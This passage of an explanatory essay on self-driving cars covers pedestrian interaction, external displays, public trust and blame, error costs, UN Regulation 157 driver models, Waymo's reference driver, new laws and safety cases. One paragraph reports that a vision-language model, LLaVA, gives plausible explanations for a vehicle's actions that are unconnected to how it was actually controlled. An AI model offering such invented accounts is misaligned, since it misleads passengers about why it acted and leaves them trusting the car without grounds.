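Human-like behaviour may also conflict with the law. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars now go round a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double yellow line, as people do. Few people stuck behind the truck would object, but pedestrians have more reason to object when cars don't stop for them. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, according to Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis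 Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024).

In his video, Fowler takes one step from the kerb and then stops to see whether the car will let him cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't. Because Fowler stood still, he may have looked as if he was waiting for the car to pass. A human driver might have misread him in the same way, though he points out that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. His experience at one crossing can't show how often Waymos fail to give way.

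A self-driving car therefore needs more than predictable behaviour when it has to interpret someone's gesture or hesitation. Behaving predictably by imitating a driver can even make matters worse, because a pedestrian who sees the car edge forward and pause as a driver would will probably assume that it also understands the situation as a driver would. She may then trust it to understand her wave. Stiff, mechanical movement would at least give her a reason not to. Trams are predictable without driving like people, because everyone knows how little they can do to avoid a collision. A self-driving car that behaves like a person should understand at least as much as its behaviour leads people to expect.

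### Displays on the outside of the car

A car can also show people what it is about to do. Waymo (2024) says that icons on the dome over its lidar show pedestrians that the car is yielding to them. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a sign at the back that shows drivers behind the car that people are crossing in front of it. Such a sign could explain an otherwise puzzling stop, though a driver with one second to react would still depend on the brake lights.

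Some experiments support these displays. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which displays got pedestrians to start crossing sooner and made them more willing to interact with the vehicle. In its own virtual-reality test, a display that adapts to what the pedestrian seems to intend led to safer and more efficient crossings than ordinary displays did. But a pedestrian who starts sooner is safer only if the car waits for her, and virtual reality removes the fear that might otherwise make her check that it will.

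A display can also draw attention to the wrong place. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking to study how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes. A sign on the nearest car describes only what that car will do. A pedestrian reading it may not be watching the next lane, where a human driver may not know she is there. Two people waiting at different points along the kerb may also both believe the car is yielding to them.

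The adaptive display brings back the original difficulty, because the car must first recognise whether someone wants to cross. If it had misread the family's wave, it would have shown them the wrong message.

### What passengers can feel

Passengers can't see what a car has detected unless it shows them, but they feel every turn and stop. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) adapted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person, to how a car's driving feels to passengers. They put 69 people in the back seats of self-driving cars in Guangzhou, China, behind a drape that hid the driver. Either a person or software from the company WeRide drove each of the three stages of a 3.4-kilometre route. After each stage, passengers said whether they thought the driver was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

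The researchers scored the answers from 0 for AI to 1 for human, so guessing would average 0.5. When WeRide's software drove, the 95 per cent interval for the average was 0.26 to 0.40, so passengers detected it more often than they would have by guessing. When a person drove, the interval was 0.38 to 0.55, which is consistent with guessing. The software failed the test, but passengers' ratings of safety and comfort didn't differ significantly between the two drivers.

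This suggests that a car doesn't have to seem human-driven to make passengers feel safe. The evidence is modest because a sample of 69 could miss a small difference, 23 of the passengers worked for WeRide, and an engineer sat in front to monitor the car. Passengers were more likely to call the driver human when their emotions had changed more during the ride. Those emotions included fear and tension, so a ride that feels human isn't necessarily calm.

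Some passengers like robotaxis because they don't drive like people. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports on 18 interviews about riding in them. Some passengers were anxious about having less control, while others thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), people demanded much greater safety from automated driving than from human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to find out why.

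In their first study, 1,745 Americans said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11 per cent would accept a self-driving car that avoided 10 per cent of the average driver's accidents. Respondents also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, and those who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

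That self-assessment could be correct, because most drivers can be safer than the average. If nine drivers have one accident each in a decade and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine out of ten are twice as safe as that. For those nine, a car that is 10 per cent safer than average would be less safe than driving themselves. In a second study, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves among all American drivers, since only half can be in the top half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers.

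The third study tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people less demanding. Half of the 1,925 participants first read that most people overrate themselves, including at driving. They then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, instead of the 73rd, and demanded less of a human driver. Their demands of a self-driving car hardly changed. Across the study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent.

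So overconfidence doesn't explain the whole demand. Shariff and colleagues attribute the rest to "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to use a program even when it performs as well as a person. But that term only describes the reluctance, which could come from a wish for control, a suspicion of unfamiliar failures, or a belief that the company's figures are wrong.

Even Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes may not be enough to make people as willing to ride with a self-driving car as with an equally safe human driver. In the first study, they were less willing at both 75 and 90 per cent fewer accidents. But the participants were imagining a service that few of them could have used. The third study took place in May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, and opinions can change quickly. Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of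 Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 per cent in the six months to April 2018. They also mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relaxed and sometimes came to trust the car too much.

These questions were about how often a car crashes, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a higher crash rate from a car that perceived the road more as they do.

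### Blame for a machine's mistakes

People often blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, asked 198 people how much the driver was to blame in short stories about crashes. Participants who read that the driver was a machine assigned more blame than those who read that the driver was human.

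A second study, with 317 people, added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed machines more than people in both unfamiliar and complex situations, while the result for simple ones was inconclusive. The researchers had expected people to make allowances for machines in unfamiliar situations, which are hard for software and easy for people. Average blame for both kinds of driver combined was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants had expected machines to make more mistakes than people, so the extra blame doesn't seem to come from disappointed expectations.

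Zhang (2021), in *The Blame Game*, found a similar double standard among 206 people who read about incidents ranging from near misses to major accidents. Judges may share it, since Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, report that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. But when a person and a machine shared control of the car, 5,000 respondents tended to blame the person more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

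Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how people assign blame for crashes that a self-driving car did not cause. Their *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023), posted by PAVE, a group that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, reports that people notice above all that the occupant was not in control. People then imagine the occupant driving and conclude that he would have avoided the crash, even though another driver caused it. The blame therefore depends on a comparison with an imagined human driver, who may be far more alert than a real one.

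None of this shows that people judge strange errors more harshly than familiar ones, because the experiments varied the driver, the situation or the severity of the crash. To test this, researchers would have to keep the car and the injury the same and change only the mistake. In one version, a robotaxi could hit a pedestrian dressed in black on an unlit road, where many human drivers would also have failed to see her. In the other, it could hit her in daylight because her patterned coat led the software to classify her as a hedge.

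Franklin and colleagues' results suggest that people would find the second crash worse, because they blame drivers more for failing at easy tasks. But they might blame a human driver just as much for the same crash.

Research on "betrayal aversion", described by Shariff and colleagues, gives another reason to expect harsh judgments. People particularly dislike being harmed by something that was supposed to protect them. When offered two vaccines, they preferred one with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with only a 1 per cent chance of not working but a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. They might react the same way when a car promoted as a safer driver kills someone.

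It could be rational to judge strange errors more harshly. Pedestrians know that drivers see badly at night, so they can carry a torch or wear something reflective, but they can't protect themselves from a mistake they would never think of. The counterargument is that a crash rate already includes the people who failed to protect themselves. If a car injures fewer people in total than a human driver would, the victims of its strange errors are also fewer than the people the human driver would have injured, though they may not be the same people.

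### Which mistakes matter most?

People may care more about which errors a car risks than about how it perceives. For *What Should AI See?* (2022), Chan, Dardashti and colleagues asked the public how serious it would be for a car's software to mistake one thing for another, such as a person for the road. Their online survey collected 5,045 answers between June 2019 and November 2020.

The answers matter because a network usually gives probabilities, and software must turn them into a decision. The simplest rule is to choose the most probable label, which treats every mistake as equally serious. The alternative is to choose the label k with the lowest expected cost:

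cost(k) = Σ c(k, y) p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the object is really y, and c(k, y) is the penalty for calling it k when it is y. Suppose the network gives a 60 per cent chance that part of an image is empty street and a 40 per cent chance that it is a dog. Under the simplest rule, which is to pick the most probable label, the software chooses street. But if missing a dog is twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing street and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing dog, so the software should choose dog.

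A car could follow the public's priorities in this way without perceiving anything as people do. But the public doesn't have a single set of priorities. Survey answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people who answered as a passenger and those who answered as someone outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a critical distance. Setting a very high penalty for missing a person also makes the car brake for people who aren't there. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the penalties from their survey in real cars.

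### Do explanations make trust more accurate?

Deng and He's interviewees complained that robotaxis gave them too little information. But constant explanations can overload a person supervising a semi-automated car, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues' review of earlier studies. The review also found that people prefer an explanation before the car acts, and that passengers mostly want one in risky situations. In a road study by Kim and colleagues, a windscreen map of the objects the car had detected increased people's trust.

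More trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. We can also apply the test described at the start, in which engineers secretly degrade a car's detection of pedestrians, to a display. A map of detected objects might pass, because a passenger who sees a cyclist through the window but not on the screen has found a real fault and should trust the car less. But most passengers won't watch that closely, and after detecting an object the car must also predict what it will do. A display in Uber's car in Tempe might have shown an object ahead and reassured anyone watching, while the software was failing to predict that the woman would cross.

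Explanations in words are easier to follow but harder to check. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed five traffic scenes to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. It seemed to give correct reasons when asked ordinary questions about what the vehicle was doing, but it failed to give factual answers to misleading ones, such as why a car was turning left when it was actually turning right. LLaVA also explained the scenes from pictures, without access to the process that had controlled the vehicle. A robotaxi with an assistant like this could give its passengers a sensible reason for braking that had nothing to do with why it braked. Passengers would feel better informed without having any better reason to trust the car.

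Researchers could test whether a display or an assistant makes passengers' trust more accurate. They would give passengers rides in a good car and a secretly degraded one, with and without explanations, and check whether the explanations helped them tell the two apart. Asking passengers whether they liked the display would measure only their comfort.

### Is public unease a reason to require human-like perception?

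Unease is itself a harm. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) gives the example of a car that avoids a collision but behaves so erratically that the person inside stops believing it is safe. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that such effects need their own risk assessment. Pedestrians have a particularly strong claim to consideration because, unlike a nervous passenger who can take another taxi, they can't choose which cars they meet.

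Unease could also lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Those lives would not be saved if people refused to ride in the cars. If human-like perception made people accept the cars sooner, a regulator could have a reason to require it even if it prevented no crashes directly.

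But human-like perception probably wouldn't remove much of the unease. In Franklin and colleagues' experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human driver for exactly the same mistake. De Freitas's participants were troubled that the person in the car wasn't in control, which would still be true if the car perceived exactly as a person does. The passengers in Guangzhou could often tell that software was driving, and felt about as safe as they did with a person. Requiring human-like perception could also delay safer cars, and so lose some of the lives in RAND's estimate.

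Shariff and colleagues say that policymakers should take public attitudes into account without adopting the public's biases. In this case, that suggests rules about how cars behave. A city could reasonably insist that robotaxis brake smoothly, make it clear when they are giving way and respond to a pedestrian's wave, and it could test all three on the street. To respond to a wave, the car would have to understand gestures, which is part of what the process view requires, but a company could use any sensors and software that worked.

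The fear that self-driving cars will fail in ways nobody can foresee is partly a judgment about risk. If that judgment is right, regulators should examine how the car perceives the road even if the public isn't worried about it.

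## How do laws and safety tests use the human driver as a yardstick?

Before regulators approve a self-driving car, they have to decide how well it must perceive the road. Several have used a careful human driver as their starting point. They work out how soon such a driver would notice a danger and brake, then require the car to do at least as well, with whatever sensors and software its maker chooses.

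### The driver in UN Regulation 157

The most detailed version is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Since January 2023 it has let them drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. These are automated driving systems, although the person in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four later supplements, and none of their summaries mentions a change to the driver models.

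The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation suggests simulating a "competent and careful human driver" in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A crash that the simulated driver avoids counts as preventable.

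The first of the regulation's two driver models is mostly a set of fixed delays. Cars wander within their lanes, so the simulated driver ignores a neighbouring car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The 1.15 seconds before braking starts is less than half the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow, because the regulators want a standard that a slow driver would fail.

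This model represents perception only as a delay of 0.4 seconds, and a car can meet the standard with lidar, radar or cameras as long as it brakes in time. But the regulation requires the manufacturer to base the system's top speed on how far its sensors can reliably detect a target.

For cut-ins there is also a binding minimum. The system must avoid a collision if:

TTC > v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

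TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed v, measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line. The other car must also hold a steady, lower speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The first term assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. A car closing at speed v needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to match the other car's speed, and dividing that distance by v gives the first term in seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allows for whatever has to happen before full braking. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is 2.02 seconds, or about 40 metres.

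The rule is sometimes stricter than the simulated driver and sometimes more lenient. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car cutting in is 1.8 metres wide, and the closing speed is 10 metres per second. If the other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the simulated driver starts braking 0.375 seconds after the tyre reaches the measuring point, and needs a gap of about 13.2 metres there to avoid a crash. The rule is stricter, since it requires the machine to cope with any gap over 11.8 metres. If the other car moves sideways at half that speed, the simulated driver has more warning and needs only about 5.5 metres. The rule then requires less than the simulated driver can achieve, and only the general duty to avoid preventable collisions covers the difference.

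### A more cautious driver

The second model, the fuzzy safety model, brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the other car is moving over quickly enough to get in the way. Then it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score, PFS, rises when the gap would be too short if the other car braked as hard as it could. The critical score, CFS, rises when a crash is likely even if the other car keeps its speed. The deceleration b, in metres per second squared, is:

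b = 4 × PFS, if CFS is 0

b = 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS is above 0

After a delay of 0.75 seconds, the driver brakes at up to 4 m/s², a comfortable rate, as a precaution, or at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

For example, a car may be travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when another, travelling at 20, starts to move into its lane. Under the regulation's formulas, the proactive score rises above zero once the gap is less than about 110 metres. At 90 metres the score is 0.52, and the driver brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The critical score rises above zero below 20 metres, and at 18 metres the driver brakes at about 5 metres per second squared. The first model does not react until the gap is below 20 metres, because only then is a collision less than 2 seconds away. The two "competent and careful" drivers can begin to react up to 9 seconds apart.

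A manufacturer can take guidance from either model. The choice matters, because any crash that the model driver fails to avoid counts as unpreventable.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response.

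The first model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it reacts too readily to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first doesn't drive like the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent, and that the second is too careful.

The comparison slightly favours the people because it excludes crashes, and so leaves out drivers who failed to brake in time. But only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes, so excluding them probably explains little of the result. The sample also leaves out distracted drivers and those who steered away instead of braking. The second omission is necessary because neither model can steer, but this also means that the regulation's model of a competent driver lacks one of the two ways people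 avoid hitting a car in front.

The simulated situations are simplified too. The regulation describes each one with a fixed set of parameters, a choice that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes but doesn't examine further. A single figure for sideways speed can't represent a real driver who starts to cut in, hesitates and then goes.

### Waymo's reference driver

Regulation 157 starts its timer after 0.375 metres of sideways movement, but many real conflicts have no such clear beginning. For example, a driver on a main road may watch a car creep out of a side street for some time before she realises that it isn't going to stop.

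Waymo's researchers base their own reference driver, NIEON, on surprise. The name stands for a driver who is not impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict. NIEON's response time comes from work by Johan Engström and colleagues at the company. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) says they propose measuring response time from when the driver first gets evidence that contradicts what she expected, and that she responds once enough of that evidence has built up.

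In a simplified example with invented numbers, a driver thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance (odds of 1 to 99) that a waiting car will pull out in front of her, and she brakes once she thinks it more likely than not. If the car accelerates sharply, each tenth of a second she watches might triple the odds. They reach 243 to 99 after half a second, and she brakes. If the car creeps forward, each tenth might multiply the odds by only 1.5, and she takes 1.2 seconds to brake. A driver who already suspected the other car, and started at a 1 in 10 chance, would react to the sharp acceleration in 0.3 seconds.

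The model Waymo uses is closer to human processing than either of the UN's because it includes what a driver expects. The same attentive driver can therefore respond quickly in one conflict and slowly in another, which a fixed delay can't reproduce. But its purpose is to determine when a good driver would have responded, and the car's own software can reach its decisions differently.

In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues, who also worked for Waymo, tested the reference driver and the company's software on reconstructions of fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, each took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The reference driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent.

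The result suggests that an attentive driver would have done far better than the people who were there, so a benchmark that includes everyone on the road is fairly lenient. The software's lead over the reference driver is less certain, because Waymo built the reference driver, the software and the simulations, and a small set of crashes from one area can't give a precise comparison. Outsiders could check the result by running the same crashes with a driver model that Waymo had no part in designing.

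The study also tested only how well each responds once a conflict has begun. A good driver prevents many crashes by not starting conflicts, for example by keeping to the speed limit or yielding at a junction. In an earlier study, Scanlon and colleagues put Waymo's software in the place of the drivers who had started such crashes, and it avoided all of them.

### What the laws require

The phrase "competent and careful" has since spread from motorways to driving in general. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must argue that their cars meet this standard in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They must also keep monitoring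 the cars on the road.

Unlike Regulation 157, the new rules don't prescribe fixed performance figures. A proposed clarification of the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver, list the behaviours they would expect of a careful driver, or do both, and the proposal doesn't presume that any approach is better. This leaves companies free to use any kind of perception, but it also gives them considerable freedom to choose the human standard, so much depends on how closely the approving authority examines that choice.

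The same rules exist in two legal forms. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that use it to approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides whether to put it into domestic law. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official who works on them told AFP it would be January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026)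 describes a plan to exempt motorway systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under Regulation 185, so they would no longer have to meet the cut-in formula.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. A vehicle must also be able to drive legally, which the Act defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car that rarely crashed but often jumped red lights could therefore fail this second requirement.

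The UK government published a draft of the principles for comment in *Automated vehicles* (2026). There are ten, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes the draft as based on how careful drivers behave, with five themes that include "hazard anticipation, perception and reaction". The draft treats perception as something a good driver does, like obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 unless the consultation changes their minds, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

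The European Union has its own law for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which was amended in 2026 to add technical specifications for cars that park themselves. The regulation's introduction, on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of "unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant situations and throughout its life. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that the regulation measures accidents per hour of driving, to remove the influence of speed. Measuring accidents per mile can give a different result. If a shuttle averaging 10 mph and a car averaging 60 mph each had one accident in 10,000 hours, their hourly rates would be equal, but the shuttle would have six times as many accidents per mile.

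American regulators are at an earlier stage. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced measures to speed up automated driving, including starting to develop "National Competency Standards" for how the cars perform. NHTSA claims these will be the first in the world able to meet American law's strict demand for objectivity. The government's July agenda lists an advance notice on performance assessments, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). An agency uses such a notice to ask for comments before it drafts a rule, so no binding standard was close.

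Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* reports that NHTSA's plans include performance tests and standards for how self-driving cars should behave, following incidents involving school buses, roadworks and emergency crews. The agency also wants to drop requirements that exist only for human drivers, such as those for brake pedals and possibly mirrors.

An objective test must give the same verdict whoever runs it. The "competent and careful" standard can't do that until someone defines it in numbers, and Olleja and colleagues' results show how much the verdict depends on those numbers. A standard like the cut-in formula would be easier to enforce than a general comparison with a good driver, but it would cover only the situations its drafters anticipated.

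### Which human should set the bar?

The average driver's accident rate is an easier standard to meet than a careful driver's. In the earlier example, nine out of ten drivers had one accident in a decade, but the average was two. A car with 1.5 accidents a decade would pass a test based on the average and fail one based on any of the nine careful drivers.

A city may reasonably want self-driving cars to make its roads safer overall, while a careful driver's passenger may reasonably want them to be as safe as careful human drivers. The British Act requires both.

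A third possibility is to compare each car with the best machine that can be built. In the quick cut-in, the simulated driver needed a gap of 13.2 metres to avoid a crash. A machine that braked just as hard, but started 0.2 seconds after the other car strayed from its normal path, would need only about 3.7 metres. If the gap were 8 metres, this machine could avoid a crash that would be excused under both the driver model and the formula. Regulation 157 acknowledges that machines may prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards.

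It also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Read literally, that is the best-machine standard or close to it. But an authority would find it hard to enforce without knowing what a better system would have done, and the human models were meant for settling that question.

Requiring every self-driving car to match the safest one could exclude cars that are safer than human drivers. If Tesla's injury crash rate turned out to be twice Waymo's, at 1.34 crashes per million miles, Tesla would fail even though its rate would be 64 per cent below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The standard would also rise whenever the leading company improved its cars, and that company would have an interest in keeping it high. A more workable rule might approve cars that do better than careful drivers and then make companies fix any crash pattern that existing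 technology could prevent.

A second weakness of human driver models is that they test for human failures. They check whether a machine reacts as quickly as an attentive driver, because slow reactions are a common reason people crash. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her, and the models don't check for that because no driver does it. A car could beat both UN models in every cut-in and still be dangerous in a way that neither was designed to detect. A simulation that gives the software the other car's exact position doesn't test perception at all, so Regulation 157 also requires tests on tracks and public roads with the real sensors.

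One clause in the regulation covers some of these errors. The system must respond to a collision, for example by stopping, if a competent and careful driver would be expected to recognise it. If a similar rule had applied in San Francisco, Cruise's taxi would have broken it when it pulled over with a woman underneath. Human perception determines which collisions the machine must recognise. This is the closest the regulation comes to the process view, but the machine may still use a pressure sensor in the bumper to recognise a collision.

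### Can a safe fleet still drive negligently?

All these standards apply to a system as a whole or to a type of situation. Phil Koopman argues that this is incomplete, and he and the law professor William Widen have proposed holding a computer driver to the same duty of care as a person. Under their proposal, if a car runs a red light and injures someone, its manufacturer would be liable for the crash as a negligent driver would, however well the rest of the fleet drives.

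Koopman starts from how we treat human drivers. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is liable even if she has driven safely for thirty years. She can't use that record to offset the injury, and the cyclist shouldn't receive less compensation because of it. Koopman sees no reason why a company should be able to make that defence.

He also worries about who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians over some distance, and a fleet of robotaxis injures 5 occupants and 13 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by 82 per cent, but pedestrian injuries rise. If three of those pedestrians were hurt because the cars ignored a crosswalk, they would still have a valid complaint despite the lower total. People who never chose to ride in the cars would bear a risk for the benefit of those who did.

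In British law, a driver commits the offence of careless driving if her driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court judges what she did on one occasion. The Automated Vehicles Act uses almost the same phrase for a different kind of standard, a level of safety across many vehicles. A fleet could meet that standard even if one of its cars drove carelessly on a particular occasion.

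The main reply to Koopman is that delaying self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. At the rates given earlier, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars about 67, so strict rules that left those miles to human drivers would lead to about 310 more injury crashes. The victims would be as real as the cyclist, although nobody could name them in advance. RAND's much larger estimate of lives lost by waiting for nearly perfect cars supports the same argument.

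This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep the cars off the road until they never make a negligent mistake. It is weaker against Koopman's proposal, because a duty of care mostly applies after a crash. The fleet can keep driving while the company compensates the people its cars negligently injured. If 3 of its 67 injury crashes were negligent, the company would pay for those three, and the 310 crashes that human drivers would have had would still be avoided. Liability would delay the cars only if it cost so much that companies withdrew or never launched them. A company whose cars crash much less than people do should usually be able to afford it, though a few very large jury awards could change that.

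The reply also assumes that the car is already known to be safer. A new fleet has no safety record, and if it turns out to be less safe than human drivers, launching it early causes deaths instead of preventing them.

American regulators already act on particular faults in fleets with good average safety records. Waymo had a good injury record but still went through the school bus recall, which repaired the cars without taking them off the road for months.

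Koopman's standard also compares the car with a person, though one in the same place at the same moment. A court would ask what a careful driver would have noticed and done. The answer is obvious for a red light, but harder for a crash in which the car had a sensor that no driver has. If lidar detected a pedestrian in the dark whom a careful driver would have missed, and the software ignored her, a court that used only the human standard would excuse the company. But Koopman treats reasonable human driving as a minimum, so a product defect claim could still succeed.

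## How can a perception process unlike ours be checked?

Regulators' driver models would not have exposed the tracking fault in Uber's test car software. Engineers could have found that fault before the Tempe crash by examining how the software tracked objects, without requiring it to track them as a person does.

This suggests a position between the outcome view and the process view. Evidence about how a car perceives can justify some trust, particularly in situations its crash record doesn't cover, even if nothing in the car resembles human sight. Human drivers don't have radar, but engineers know that sunlight hardly affects it, so we have good reason to expect it to keep working in low sun.

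### Making the case for safety

A safety case for a robotaxi might begin with the claim that the car is acceptably safe to drive in Austin at night. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the software detects pedestrians early enough for the car to stop, and that the car slows down when its view is poor. The company has to support each claim with evidence such as track tests or driving records.

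UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Phil Koopman as its main author, describes what a safety case should cover. It lists many hazards to consider and calls for an independent assessment. It also calls for the company to keep checking its assumptions after launch. It sets no pass mark and has no list of compulsory sensors. Suppose a company had assumed its staff would never need to help more than 20 cars at once. A blackout like San Francisco's would prove that assumption wrong, and the company would have to revise its safety case as well as rescue the cars.

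An assessor can use a safety case to find claims that lack evidence. But a well-organised argument doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and the assessor may also miss a hazard that nobody at the company thought of.

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic parts and software that malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is about finding hazards that arise when everything in the car works as designed but its sensing or understanding isn't good enough. The crash in Tempe was largely of this kind, since the radar and lidar were working.

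Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun on a wet road. They then improve the design or bar the car from driving in those conditions, and test the result. They also search for unknown hazards by driving on varied roads and simulating unusual combinations of conditions. If a search finds twelve new hazards in its first month and none in its sixth, probably few remain on the roads it covered. But nobody can count those that remain, and the search provides little evidence about hazards in a city where the company has never driven.

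### How rarely must perception fail?

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides on machine perception, worked out how reliable a car's perception would have to be to match human drivers. He started from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving in the United States, or about one death every 1.8 million hours. He assumed that in easy conditions a car makes ten safety-critical decisions an hour, such as whether the shape ahead is a plastic bag or a person. The error budget for each decision is then:

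5.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁸

That allows one fatal mistake in about 18 million decisions. For city traffic, darkness or bad weather, Lala assumed 100 decisions an hour, which allows one in about 180 million. He thinks difficult driving probably requires even more decisions an hour.

Lala attributes every road death to a failure of human perception, which may make the budget too lenient. If only half the deaths had that cause, a machine would have to be twice as reliable as the budget requires to match human perception. He also treats every missed person as a death, which makes the budget too strict, because many missed pedestrians are not in the car's path and some of those the car hits survive.

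Lala notes that AI developers consider a miss rate of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent excellent. Even 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, is about 1,800 times the budget for easy conditions. However, miss rates usually come from tests on single images, and a car records many images of a pedestrian before it has to brake, so such software wouldn't necessarily kill 1,800 times as many people as human drivers do.

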